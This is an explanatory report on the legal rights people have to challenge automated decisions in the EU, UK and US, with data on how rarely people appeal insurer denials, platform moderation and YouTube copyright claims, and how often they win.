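# Why people rarely challenge automated decisions, and who makes the right to challenge them work

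## What rights do people have to challenge an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with little or no human judgement in the individual case. For example, a lender's scoring model refuses a loan, a ride-hailing company's fraud software locks out a driver, or a platform's filter deletes a post. Many laws give the person affected some way to object, such as a right to an explanation, a correction, a human review or an appeal. A contestability right is any legal right of this kind. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing alone. A 1995 European directive made this a general right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main personal-data law, has included it since 2018.

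Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and is refused four minutes later. A credit bureau sent the lender a score, the lender's software compared it with a threshold, and no employee opened the file. She might ask for the reasons, or ask the lender or the bureau to correct wrong data about her. She might ask for a human at the lender to look again, which is called an internal review because the lender made the decision. Or she might appeal to someone independent of the lender, which is called an external review. A tribunal, a certified dispute body or an ombudsman can carry out an external review. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints, usually free of charge and often without the power to make binding decisions.

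An explanation doesn't reverse the refusal, and the applicant may learn only that the lender was right. Correcting her record will help with the next lender too, but it doesn't automatically reopen the old decision, so she has to ask for a new one. An internal reviewer can reverse the refusal if they have the authority and look at more than the score. An external reviewer can reverse it against the lender's will, but only where the law makes the outcome binding.

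Whether a person can challenge a decision depends mostly on the reasons they are given. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, illustrates this with a job applicant in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the summary of a comment Thornhill filed with the Colorado Department of Law in October 2026. An employer who tells an applicant only that it considered "employment information" gives them nothing to check. If the employer instead writes that its records show four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also separates a complaint that the data is wrong from a complaint that the data is right but nobody should rely on the score built from it. A right to correction covers the first complaint, but the second needs a reviewer.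 Without a specific objection, that reviewer has only the same file and score as before.

### The main legal sources

No single law gives everyone all four rights. The table covers the main sources in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Law and right | Who is covered | What triggers the right | Who must act first | Where the person goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): explanation | Anyone whose personal data an organisation under the GDPR handles | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person, with an access request | Data protection authority or court |
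| GDPR Article 16: correction | The same people | Inaccurate or incomplete personal data, whoever or whatever decided | The person | Data protection authority or court |
| GDPR Article 22: limits on automated decisions, human review | The same people | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation must stay within the exceptions; the person must ask for the review | Data protection authority or court |
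| EU AI Act Article 86: explanation | People affected by a decision that relies on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | Significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The person | Market surveillance authority or court |
| Digital Services Act Article 17: reasons | Users of hosting services, including platforms | Removal or demotion of content, or suspension of an account or payments | The provider, which must send its reasons | Internal complaint |
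| Digital Services Act Articles 20 and 21: review and appeal | Users of all but the smallest platforms, including people who reported content | The same restrictions, or a rejected report | The user | Dispute body or court |
| US credit law: adverse-action notice | Credit applicants | A refusal, by human or machine | The lender, which must send a notice; the applicant must dispute errors | Credit bureau, regulator or court |
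| US health insurance law: appeals | Members of most private health plans | A refusal to pay for care, by human or machine | The insurer, which must send a notice; the patient must appeal | Insurer's internal review, then an independent reviewer |
| Colorado law on automated decision-making technology: disclosure, correction, reconsideration | People whom such technology affects in decisions such as hiring | An adverse outcome to which an automated output contributed | The organisation must disclose; the person must ask for correction or reconsideration | A human reviewer at the organisation |
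| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D: safeguards | Anyone whose personal data an organisation under UK law handles | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation must provide the safeguards; the person must use them | Data protection regulator or court |

Under some of these laws, people's rights depend heavily on how much of the decision was automated, but the American rules on credit and health insurance apply in the same way whether a clerk, a formula or a machine-learning model made the decision. A US lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and an applicant who finds an error in a credit report can dispute it. However, federal credit law gives applicants no general right to have a human reconsider the application. A health insurer, by contrast, must review its own refusal if the patient asks. If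 the dispute involves medical judgement, the patient can then go to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer.

Platform users in the EU have the most ways to challenge a decision. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists three: a complaint to the platform, which must review its decision promptly; a certified dispute body, which usually costs the user little or nothing but cannot bind the platform; and the national courts. Users don't have to follow that order. These rights, too, cover moderation decisions by people as well as by software, though the platform must disclose any use of automation in its statement of reasons.

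### The limit to "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 is the best known of these provisions, but it is much narrower than its reputation suggests. It restricts only a *decision* that rests *solely* on automated processing and has *legal or similarly significant effects*. A cancelled contract or a refused social benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, so Article 22 covers the woman with the loan if nobody at the lender took part in the decision.

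An organisation may still take such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards, and these vary.

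Everything then turns on how much human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. If a signature were enough, any organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close that gap in guidelines of 2017, which Rijo quotes: the involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". A Dutch case shows how a court applies the test. Four Uber drivers challenged the company's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. As Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports, the court held for three of the four that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information, or enough authority, to change the outcome. Employees had been involved and it made no difference.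 (A later fine of €825 million on Uber also concerned automated decisions under Article 22.)

The Court of Justice of the EU also widened the rule in December 2023, when it held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant could not have obtained a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

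So the loan applicant can go to the bureau as well as the lender. This matters especially for getting an explanation, because the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) is tied to Article 22 decisions. The Court has since ruled, in a case on the firm Dun & Bradstreet, that a company cannot refuse to answer just by claiming trade secrecy. But whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a matter of degree. A loan officer who reads the score beside payslips and a business plan, and sometimes lends against its advice, probably stays outside Article 22. A great many decisions are made in a similar way, with software ranking or recommending and an employee mostly following it.

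The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, handles such cases better because Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions. Even if a human made the decision, the person affected can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, as long as the human relied on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

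### The state of the law in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both the AI Act and the GDPR under the name Digital Omnibus. Only the changes to the AI Act have become law. The Parliament approved them in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The Commission's proposal delayed the rules for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the proposal postponed, but the definition of a high-risk system is inside it. If someone invokes Article 86 early, a lender may well argue that no system counts as high-risk yet.

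The changes to the GDPR are still a proposal, so Article 22 remains as it has been since 2018. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament should settle its position in February, and that the two can begin to negotiate only after that.

Two parts of the dispute affect people who want to challenge a decision. The first is whether Article 22 is a prohibition. The data protection authorities have read it as one, which means that an organisation outside the exceptions breaks the law whether or not anybody objects. The Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member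 states also resisted the change. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition, and a Council draft of 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026) retains the person's "right not to be subject to" such decisions. In the Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

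The same Council draft would, however, widen the contract exception. At present, a person can argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have decided just as well. Under the draft, a company could call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki describes, applied the proposed change to the Uber deactivations and concluded that the company would have been in a stronger position. The institute is not neutral, and its legal argument concerns a hypothetical case, but the conclusion does follow from the draft's wording. The drivers would keep the right to demand human review afterwards, but they could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have made the decision from the start.

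The other dispute is over access requests. Six Uber drivers used them to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and in a similar case its competitor Ola, to disclose personal data and information about some of their automated systems. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. An employer could try to argue that a request for evidence in an employment dispute is such an abuse. The Council's May draft is narrower because the organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention.

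The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. British organisations may now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, though they face tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender no longer has to fit its scoring model into one of Article 22's three exceptions, and the applicant is protected by her chance to object afterwards.

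In the United States, recent changes are happening at state level. Colorado's Department of Law issued an interim draft of the rules under its new act on 6 October 2026. Much of the act's practical value depends on how specific the final rules require the reasons given for a decision to be. Thornhill asked for more than the draft contained, including records of what the human reviewer considered. California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027.

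### Who has to act

Several of these laws require the organisation to send people information they haven't requested, such as a platform's statement of reasons, a lender's notice or an insurer's letter of refusal. But people have to ask for a corrected record, a human reviewer or an independent appeal, usually within a deadline. Even a prohibition is enforced only if a person reports a breach or an authority looks for one. In the EU, most people discover that an automated decision took place by using their right of access, as Rijo notes, so they have to make a request before they know there is a decision to challenge.

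Few people are well placed to do all this alone, and many of those who make progress have an intermediary, meaning a person, organisation or tool that helps them challenge a decision or challenges it for them. It may be a welfare adviser who recognises a faulty benefits letter, a doctor who writes to the insurer, a union that pays for a lawsuit, a company that files claims for a share of the proceeds, or a chatbot that drafts the appeal. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf. But an intermediary needs a client, who in most cases has to come forward first.

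## How often do people appeal?

People formally challenge only a small share of the decisions that go against them. This share, the appeal rate, is about 0.3% for rejected claims in health plans sold on the US government's insurance marketplace and 0.5% for copyright claims on YouTube. It is roughly 6% to 9% for moderation decisions on the biggest social platforms in the EU, and 11.5% for refusals of treatment in the private plans that cover many older Americans. Those who appeal often win. The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that end wholly or partly in the person's favour, is mostly between 30% and 80%.

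Appeal rates vary so much partly because each system counts something different as a decision. A duplicate hospital bill and a refused operation each count as one denied claim, and a deleted video and a delisted pair of shoes each count as one moderation decision. The systems also differ in how much is decided by software, and most of the organisations don't publish this.

### Rejected claims in marketplace health plans

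Americans who have no insurance through an employer or a public programme can buy a plan on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. Insurers there must report how many claims they deny and how many of those denials their members appeal. KFF, a non-profit that researches US health policy, analyses these reports every year, most recently in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). In 2024 the insurers received about 451 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, and they ultimately denied 19% of them.

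| Stage | Claims in 2024 | Per 100,000 denied claims |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer denies an in-network claim | about 85 million | 100,000 |
| Member appeals to the insurer | at least 262,982 | 309 |
| Insurer upholds its denial | 165,863 | 195 |
| Member appeals to an independent reviewer | at least 5,881 | 7 |

About 3 in 1,000 denied claims reach an internal appeal, and about 7 in 100,000 reach anyone outside the insurer. Both figures are minimums because the federal agency that publishes the data withholds any count below ten, and KFF treats those counts as zero. Appeals would still be rare with the withheld counts included. The 157 reporting insurers could have at most about 1,400 uncounted appeals at each stage, which would raise the external figure to no more than 9 in 100,000.

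KFF reports that insurers upheld their denials in 66% of appeals, but 165,863 upheld denials out of 262,982 appeals is 63%. A share of 66% implies a total of about 251,000 appeals. KFF's methods section doesn't give the total used for this percentage. Perhaps KFF left out insurers that had no usable count of upheld denials. With either percentage, patients won a little over a third of their appeals, assuming that insurers reversed every denial they did not uphold.

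Only about 4% of denials upheld on appeal went on to an external reviewer, though some members didn't have that option because external review is open only for certain types of claims.

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by staff. Insurers process claims with proprietary automated systems, and KFF notes that the public knows very little about them. With nearly 500 million claims a year, software must do much of the sorting, but the federal data don't show how much, or whether people appeal its decisions more or less often than those made by staff.

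The reasons for the 85 million denials also matter. Insurers gave an administrative reason, such as a duplicate or late claim, for 25% of denials and only "other" for 36%. Another 13% concerned services that the plan excludes. Only 5% rested on a judgement that the treatment was not medically necessary, the kind of judgement a second reader is most likely to disagree with. If all 262,982 appeals concerned denials of this kind, the appeal rate for them would be about 6%, twenty times the headline rate. That is a rough upper limit, because insurers can give several reasons for one claim and KFF's percentages count reasons rather than claims. But it suggests that 0.3% understates how often patients appeal the denials that most resemble a judgement about them.

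Some of the denials did not harm the patient. If a doctor's office corrects a faulty bill and resubmits it, and the insurer pays, the claim is no longer counted as denied. But if the office files a new claim instead, the old one still counts as a denial, even though the insurer has paid for the treatment.

The claims data cover only bills for treatment already given, so they leave out every case in which an insurer refused permission beforehand. They also leave out employers' plans, which insure most people under 65, and 52 insurers that had left the marketplace or operated in states that now run their own. KFF had to revise its analysis for the previous year, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* by Lo, Long and colleagues (2025), after the agency corrected its files, so 2023 figures that predate the March 2026 revision may be wrong.

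### Refusals of treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65. Nearly all its members need their insurer's permission, known as prior authorisation, before certain expensive kinds of care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and refused 4.1 million of them in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed (about 380,000).

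The appeal rate is nearly 40 times that for marketplace claims, but the two rates cover different kinds of denial, so the gap is a poor measure of older Americans' willingness to appeal. A prior authorisation request concerns care that a clinician has ordered and the patient is waiting for, which gives the doctor a reason to get involved. The 4.1 million also include no late or duplicate bills.

Even within Medicare, appeal rates vary widely. Patients or doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires permission for only a few services. In 2022, its appeal rate was 19.6% for non-emergency ambulance transport and 1.5% for certain medical equipment, such as power wheelchairs. Appeals over equipment succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 26% for ambulance transport. Equipment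 appeals may have succeeded more often because only people with strong cases appealed.

The Medicare Advantage appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019, though it barely moved between 2023 and 2024. Insurers use artificial intelligence to help review requests, but the federal data don't record which refusals came from software and which from a clinician. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of such technology.

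No appeal rates are available for 2025, only the share of appeals that succeeded. A new federal rule made insurers post figures on their own websites by the end of March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles those of the largest companies. These insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private insurance under the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace. The rule requires only percentages, so insurers don't have to disclose how many people appealed. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. A federal rule proposed in 2026 would require the counts.

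The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 doesn't show that Medicare Advantage appeals became harder to win, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to insurers with at least 2.5% of the market. KFF also weighted each insurer by its membership. Kaiser, which reversed just 40% of the refusals its members appealed in 2025, therefore counts in proportion to its size, even though its members hardly ever appealed in 2024.

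Medicare Advantage also differs from the marketplace in that a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal. The patient doesn't have to know that the reviewer exists. KFF reports that the US health department's inspector general has suggested this may make insurers look harder at the first appeal, and could help explain why they reverse more of their decisions there.

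### Why surveys find far more appeals than records do

Surveys suggest that people appeal much more often than insurers' records indicate. The appeal rate in those records is below 1%, but in a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, about half of those who recalled being refused recommended care had challenged the refusal.

Surveys and insurers' records give different appeal rates mostly because they count different things. Surveys count people and the refusals they remember, which tend to be the ones that hurt, such as a scan or a drug that the doctor recommended and the insurer wouldn't pay for. The records count claims, including every bill the insurer rejected, however trivial the reason.

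By rough arithmetic, the same behaviour can give an appeal rate of 50% or 1.5%, depending on whether challenges are divided by the number of people who remember a refusal or by the number of denied claims. Enrolment figures from KFF imply that marketplace plans on HealthCare.gov had nearly 15 million members in 2025, so 85 million denied claims come to almost six per member per year. But in a KFF poll of January 2026, only a third of insured adults said that an insurer had refused them a prescribed service or medicine in the past two years. On these figures, 100 members would have about 580 denied claims in a year, but perhaps 17 of the members would remember a refusal from that year. If half of those 17 challenged it, there would be eight or nine challenges, or about 1.5% of the denied claims.

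This still leaves a gap, because the insurers recorded only about two formal appeals per 100 members. Part of the gap probably comes from what people count as a challenge. Someone who rings the insurer, or whose doctor sends in a corrected bill, may well tell an interviewer that they challenged the decision, but the insurer will not log an appeal. Others will have contested a refusal of prior authorisation, which the claims data leave out. The poll also covered people with all kinds of insurance, and the poll and the claims data don't cover exactly the same period, so the calculation gives only an order of magnitude.

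The results also depend on how the question is worded. In another survey, run by KFF in 2023, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Those problems included much more than refusals, and the figure leaves out people who challenged a decision without filing a formal appeal.

The surveys are the better guide to whether people challenge a refusal that matters to them. The records are the right source for how many of an insurer's decisions are reviewed because a patient objected, and they show that almost none are.

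### Content moderation in the EU

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves under the Act, and that the platforms had reversed 30% of them. The Commission did not report how many decisions users could have appealed, so the appeal rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

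We can estimate the total number of decisions from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, because platforms must send it the reasons for each one. In August 2026 it held 3.7 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, 42% of which the platforms had labelled as fully automated. The volume fluctuates a lot. Kamanda's *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions* counted more than 10 billion in another six-month period. If the half-yearly total stayed between those two levels, platforms made 15 to 40 billion decisions in two years and users appealed between 0.4% and 1.1% of them.

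That overall rate is not very informative, however. Maynard points out in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* that a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. A merchant with a delisted product is in a very different position from a person whose account has disappeared.

Rates for single platforms are more informative, and it has been possible to calculate them since 2026. The largest platforms have had to report in a common format since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They published the first such reports in February 2026 and a second round in August. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* extracts the complaint figures from the first round, which covers the second half of 2025. The number of decisions comes from *Disarranged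 Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), which collects the actions that each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms. Such actions make up nearly all moderation on most of the platforms.

| Platform, second half of 2025 | Own-initiative actions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints that led to a reversal |
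|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7 | 36% |
| YouTube, including advertisements | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 10% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 12% |

TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the Commission's database as fully automated, so its 6% appeal rate is close to the rate for decisions that software makes alone. It is hard to say whether the same is true of the other platforms' rates. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet they labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated.

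These rates are approximate. Some of the complaints come from people who reported a post and objected when the platform left it up, so they don't correspond to any action in the table. The platforms' two sets of official figures also often disagree. TikTok reported 259 million own-initiative actions but entered only 169 million in the database, and using the database figure would raise its rate from 6% to 9%. The gap is even larger for Snapchat, which reported 19.8 million actions and entered fewer than 0.7 million. Its users complained about 0.7% of its decisions by the first figure and 19% by the second. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between the two sources at all eight platforms they examined, and they advise against drawing comparisons from either source without cross-checking.

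Reversal rates differ even more than complaint rates. Maynard calculates that 39% of 45.3 million complaints ended in a full or partial reversal across all the very large services that disclosed outcomes. Google Shopping reversed 90% and the fashion retailer SHEIN 94%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. Adding those complaints to the denominator lowers the overall rate to 28%, so differences in how analysts treat undisclosed outcomes could explain part of the difference between Maynard's 39% and the Commission's 30%.

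YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, over 90% of all such suspensions by very large platforms. The published numbers don't show whether a great many of its 7 million complaints were baseless or YouTube applies the label freely.

Very few users go beyond the platform's own review. People brought 14,989 cases to the independent dispute bodies in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. As with the American insurers, the organisation that made the decision does almost all the reviewing.

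### Copyright claims on YouTube

Content ID, YouTube's copyright system, is the most automated of the systems with published appeal figures. Rightsholders such as record labels and film studios supply reference copies of their work, and software compares uploaded videos with them. When the software finds a match, it takes the action the rightsholder chose in advance, such as blocking the video or taking its advertising revenue. YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, according to its transparency report, as cited in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

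Uploaders can win a dispute even when the software was right, so the 67% doesn't show that it was wrong in two-thirds of disputed claims. Each dispute goes first to the rightsholder, who is the other party. Under the procedure in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the rightsholder has 30 days to drop the claim, uphold it or request the removal of the video, and the claim expires if they don't respond. For the second half of 2023, Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes all the uploaders' wins to claimants who either released the claim or didn't reply in time. Some of those claimants will have recognised a mistake, while others may have decided that a video with few views wasn't worth pursuing.

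An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal, and in 2025 those who did won 75% of the time. If neither side backs down, YouTube restores the video and the rightsholder must go to court to pursue the claim. Only 10,698 claims reached this stage, about 4 in every million, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Uploaders contested 9.9% of the video removals requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. One likely reason is that a removal takes the video offline, whereas rightsholders chose to take the advertising revenue in over 90% of Content ID claims, which usually leaves the video up and costs a hobbyist little or nothing. Another possible reason is that more of the web-form requests are illegitimate. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of them to be probable false claims of ownership, and attempted abuse was over ten times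 as common on the web form as in YouTube's other copyright tools.

Unlike the insurers and the social platforms, YouTube also publishes separate dispute rates for automated and manual claims. Rightsholders can claim a video by hand if the software has missed it. In 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones. Google found a similar gap in 2023 and attributes it to years of tuning the software. That may be right, but manual claims also involve harder cases, since they concern videos that the software did not match. Only about 6.9 million claims were manual in 2024, so even at about half the dispute rate, automated claims produced more than 99% of the disputes.

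## Do people ask for explanations and corrections, and do the answers help?

Few people ask an organisation what it does with their data, and fewer still ask about an automated decision. Those who ask usually get a reply, but the reply tends to describe the organisation's methods in general terms and leave out why the organisation decided against them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people are entitled to more than a general description. But even a good explanation of how a model works rarely shows that its decision was wrong. A person usually has to find a false entry in their data or a relevant fact that the organisation ignored.

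### How many people ask

*Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) reports a survey of 835 people in Britain about automated decisions and data rights. Only 10% had ever asked an organisation how it processed their personal data. Another 13% didn't know they could, and 77% had never felt the need. The 10% includes people whose requests had nothing to do with automated decisions, so the share who had asked about one is probably much lower.

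Of the same respondents, 96% thought that a human should review automated decisions in at least some cases, and 45% wanted every decision reviewed, whatever the outcome. But 56% did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them, and people can't ask about a decision they haven't noticed. The respondents were fairly young and well educated, so the population as a whole may use these rights even less.

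Other research has found similar results. Kwon, Corren and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 201 studies and other sources on data rights. In one of these, the 2019 Eurobarometer, an EU-wide opinion survey, the right to avoid automated decisions was one of the two least-known data rights. More people knew about the rights to see and delete their data, but knowing about a right doesn't mean using it. In another survey in the review, about 40% of people said before the GDPR took effect that they would "definitely" use their right to have data deleted. One to two years later, only about 15% had done so. Some companies received no access requests in a full year. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research published up to March 2022 and also found that greater awareness of the law does not necessarily lead people to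 act on it.

People take more action when the data matter to them. Kwon and colleagues cite genetic testing customers, some of whom download their data and watch for changes in the company's terms. Similarly, patients rarely appeal a rejected health insurance bill but often challenge a refusal of care that they remember.

Complaints to regulators are another possible measure, but many regulators did not count the relevant ones separately. For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) sent a questionnaire to the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, and 21 replied. About half, including the French, German and Dutch authorities, had no separate figures for complaints about the right of access. Only two authorities, in Malta and Spain, mentioned a complaint about access to information on automated decisions, and each reported just one. The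 Maltese complaint was older than the GDPR, so the Spanish one was the only one reported from roughly the first three years of the law.

In the Spanish case, CaixaBank Payments refused a man a credit card. He asked the company for his data, then complained to the Spanish authority that its answer was incomplete. The authority agreed, because the company had not explained the logic of the decision or told him that an automated system had made it. The authority ordered the company to answer in full.

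Custers and Heijne did not ask about complaints under Article 22 itself, so their survey doesn't show how many people complained that a company had refused them a human review. The GDPR also doesn't require companies to publish how many requests they receive. As a result, these rights have no European appeal rate like those for American insurers or social platforms.

### What people receive when they ask

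Wulf and Seizov also tested the right of access by asking 100 companies and public bodies how they used AI and automated decisions. They or their colleagues already had dealings with each one. Getting a reply was fairly easy. 64 organisations gave their answer after the first message, and half of all final answers arrived within 12 days. But 15 organisations needed four to eight messages, and the slowest took 112 days.

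The answers were poor. Of the 100 organisations, only 18 fully explained their use of AI, 45 explained it partly, 6 gave no clear answer, and 31 said that they made no automated decisions. Some of the denials were hard to believe, such as those from the car-sharing companies DriveNow and WeShare, which reported no automated processing of any kind. Eight airlines and a frequent-flyer programme probably use very similar systems, but their answers varied widely. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, while Lufthansa mentioned credit checks and an automated process for detecting stolen cards. About a third of the organisations copied their privacy policy or referred to it, and a German online newspaper sent more than 19,000 words.

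Answers about credit checks gave especially little detail. Of the 22 companies that disclosed automated checks, only the online optician Mister Spex came close to what most survey respondents wanted. It said it used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the risk of payment problems from a customer's address and payment history. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, mentioned only "modern mathematical statistical procedures" and treated everything else as a trade secret. Advanzia Bank, which sets credit card limits automatically, asked customers to understand that it could not share the logic.

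The sample was not random, so these percentages don't describe companies in general. The researchers wrote as ordinary customers, and most presumably had not been refused anything. A company might explain a particular refusal more fully than its general practice, or more cautiously if it expects a lawsuit.

Custers and Heijne asked regulators what companies usually provide, and what they ought to provide, when someone asks about an automated decision. They sent no requests of their own.

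| Information | Authorities saying companies usually provide it | Authorities calling it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Data from other sources | 7 of 11 | 13 of 16 |
| Data inferred about the person | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| Category or profile assigned to the person | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
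| The algorithm's code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

Companies usually return the information people gave them and seldom describe how they used it. Article 15(1)(h) requires such a description, yet five of the 16 authorities did not consider it essential. Ten of the 21 authorities said that companies cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain, though they did not say how often. Many authorities left the questions blank, and the answers are the impressions of a few officials, but those impressions match the responses Wulf and Seizov received.

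Studies of ordinary access requests, which needn't involve an automated decision, show similar results. Kwon and colleagues report that companies answer most requests within the GDPR's one-month deadline but often leave data out. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) summarises a study in which ten people filed four or five requests each. The researchers again found poor answers and breaches of the law.

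### A phone contract for ten euros a month

All of these requests predate the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the Court of Justice set out what a company has to explain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the case, a contract costing ten euros a month, based on an automated check by a credit agency. heise online's *ECJ* identifies the agency as Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK had reason to suspect a mistake because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog.

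CK asked the agency how it had assessed her and then complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment, but the agency claimed business secrecy, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) recounts. Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information nor properly explaining why it couldn't.

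That decision was final, but CK still had no proper explanation. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* says the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision. Nobody had settled exactly what the credit agency had to disclose, and this question went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which referred it to the Court of Justice in 2022. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025.

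The Court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm or listing every step in the calculation would not achieve this. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

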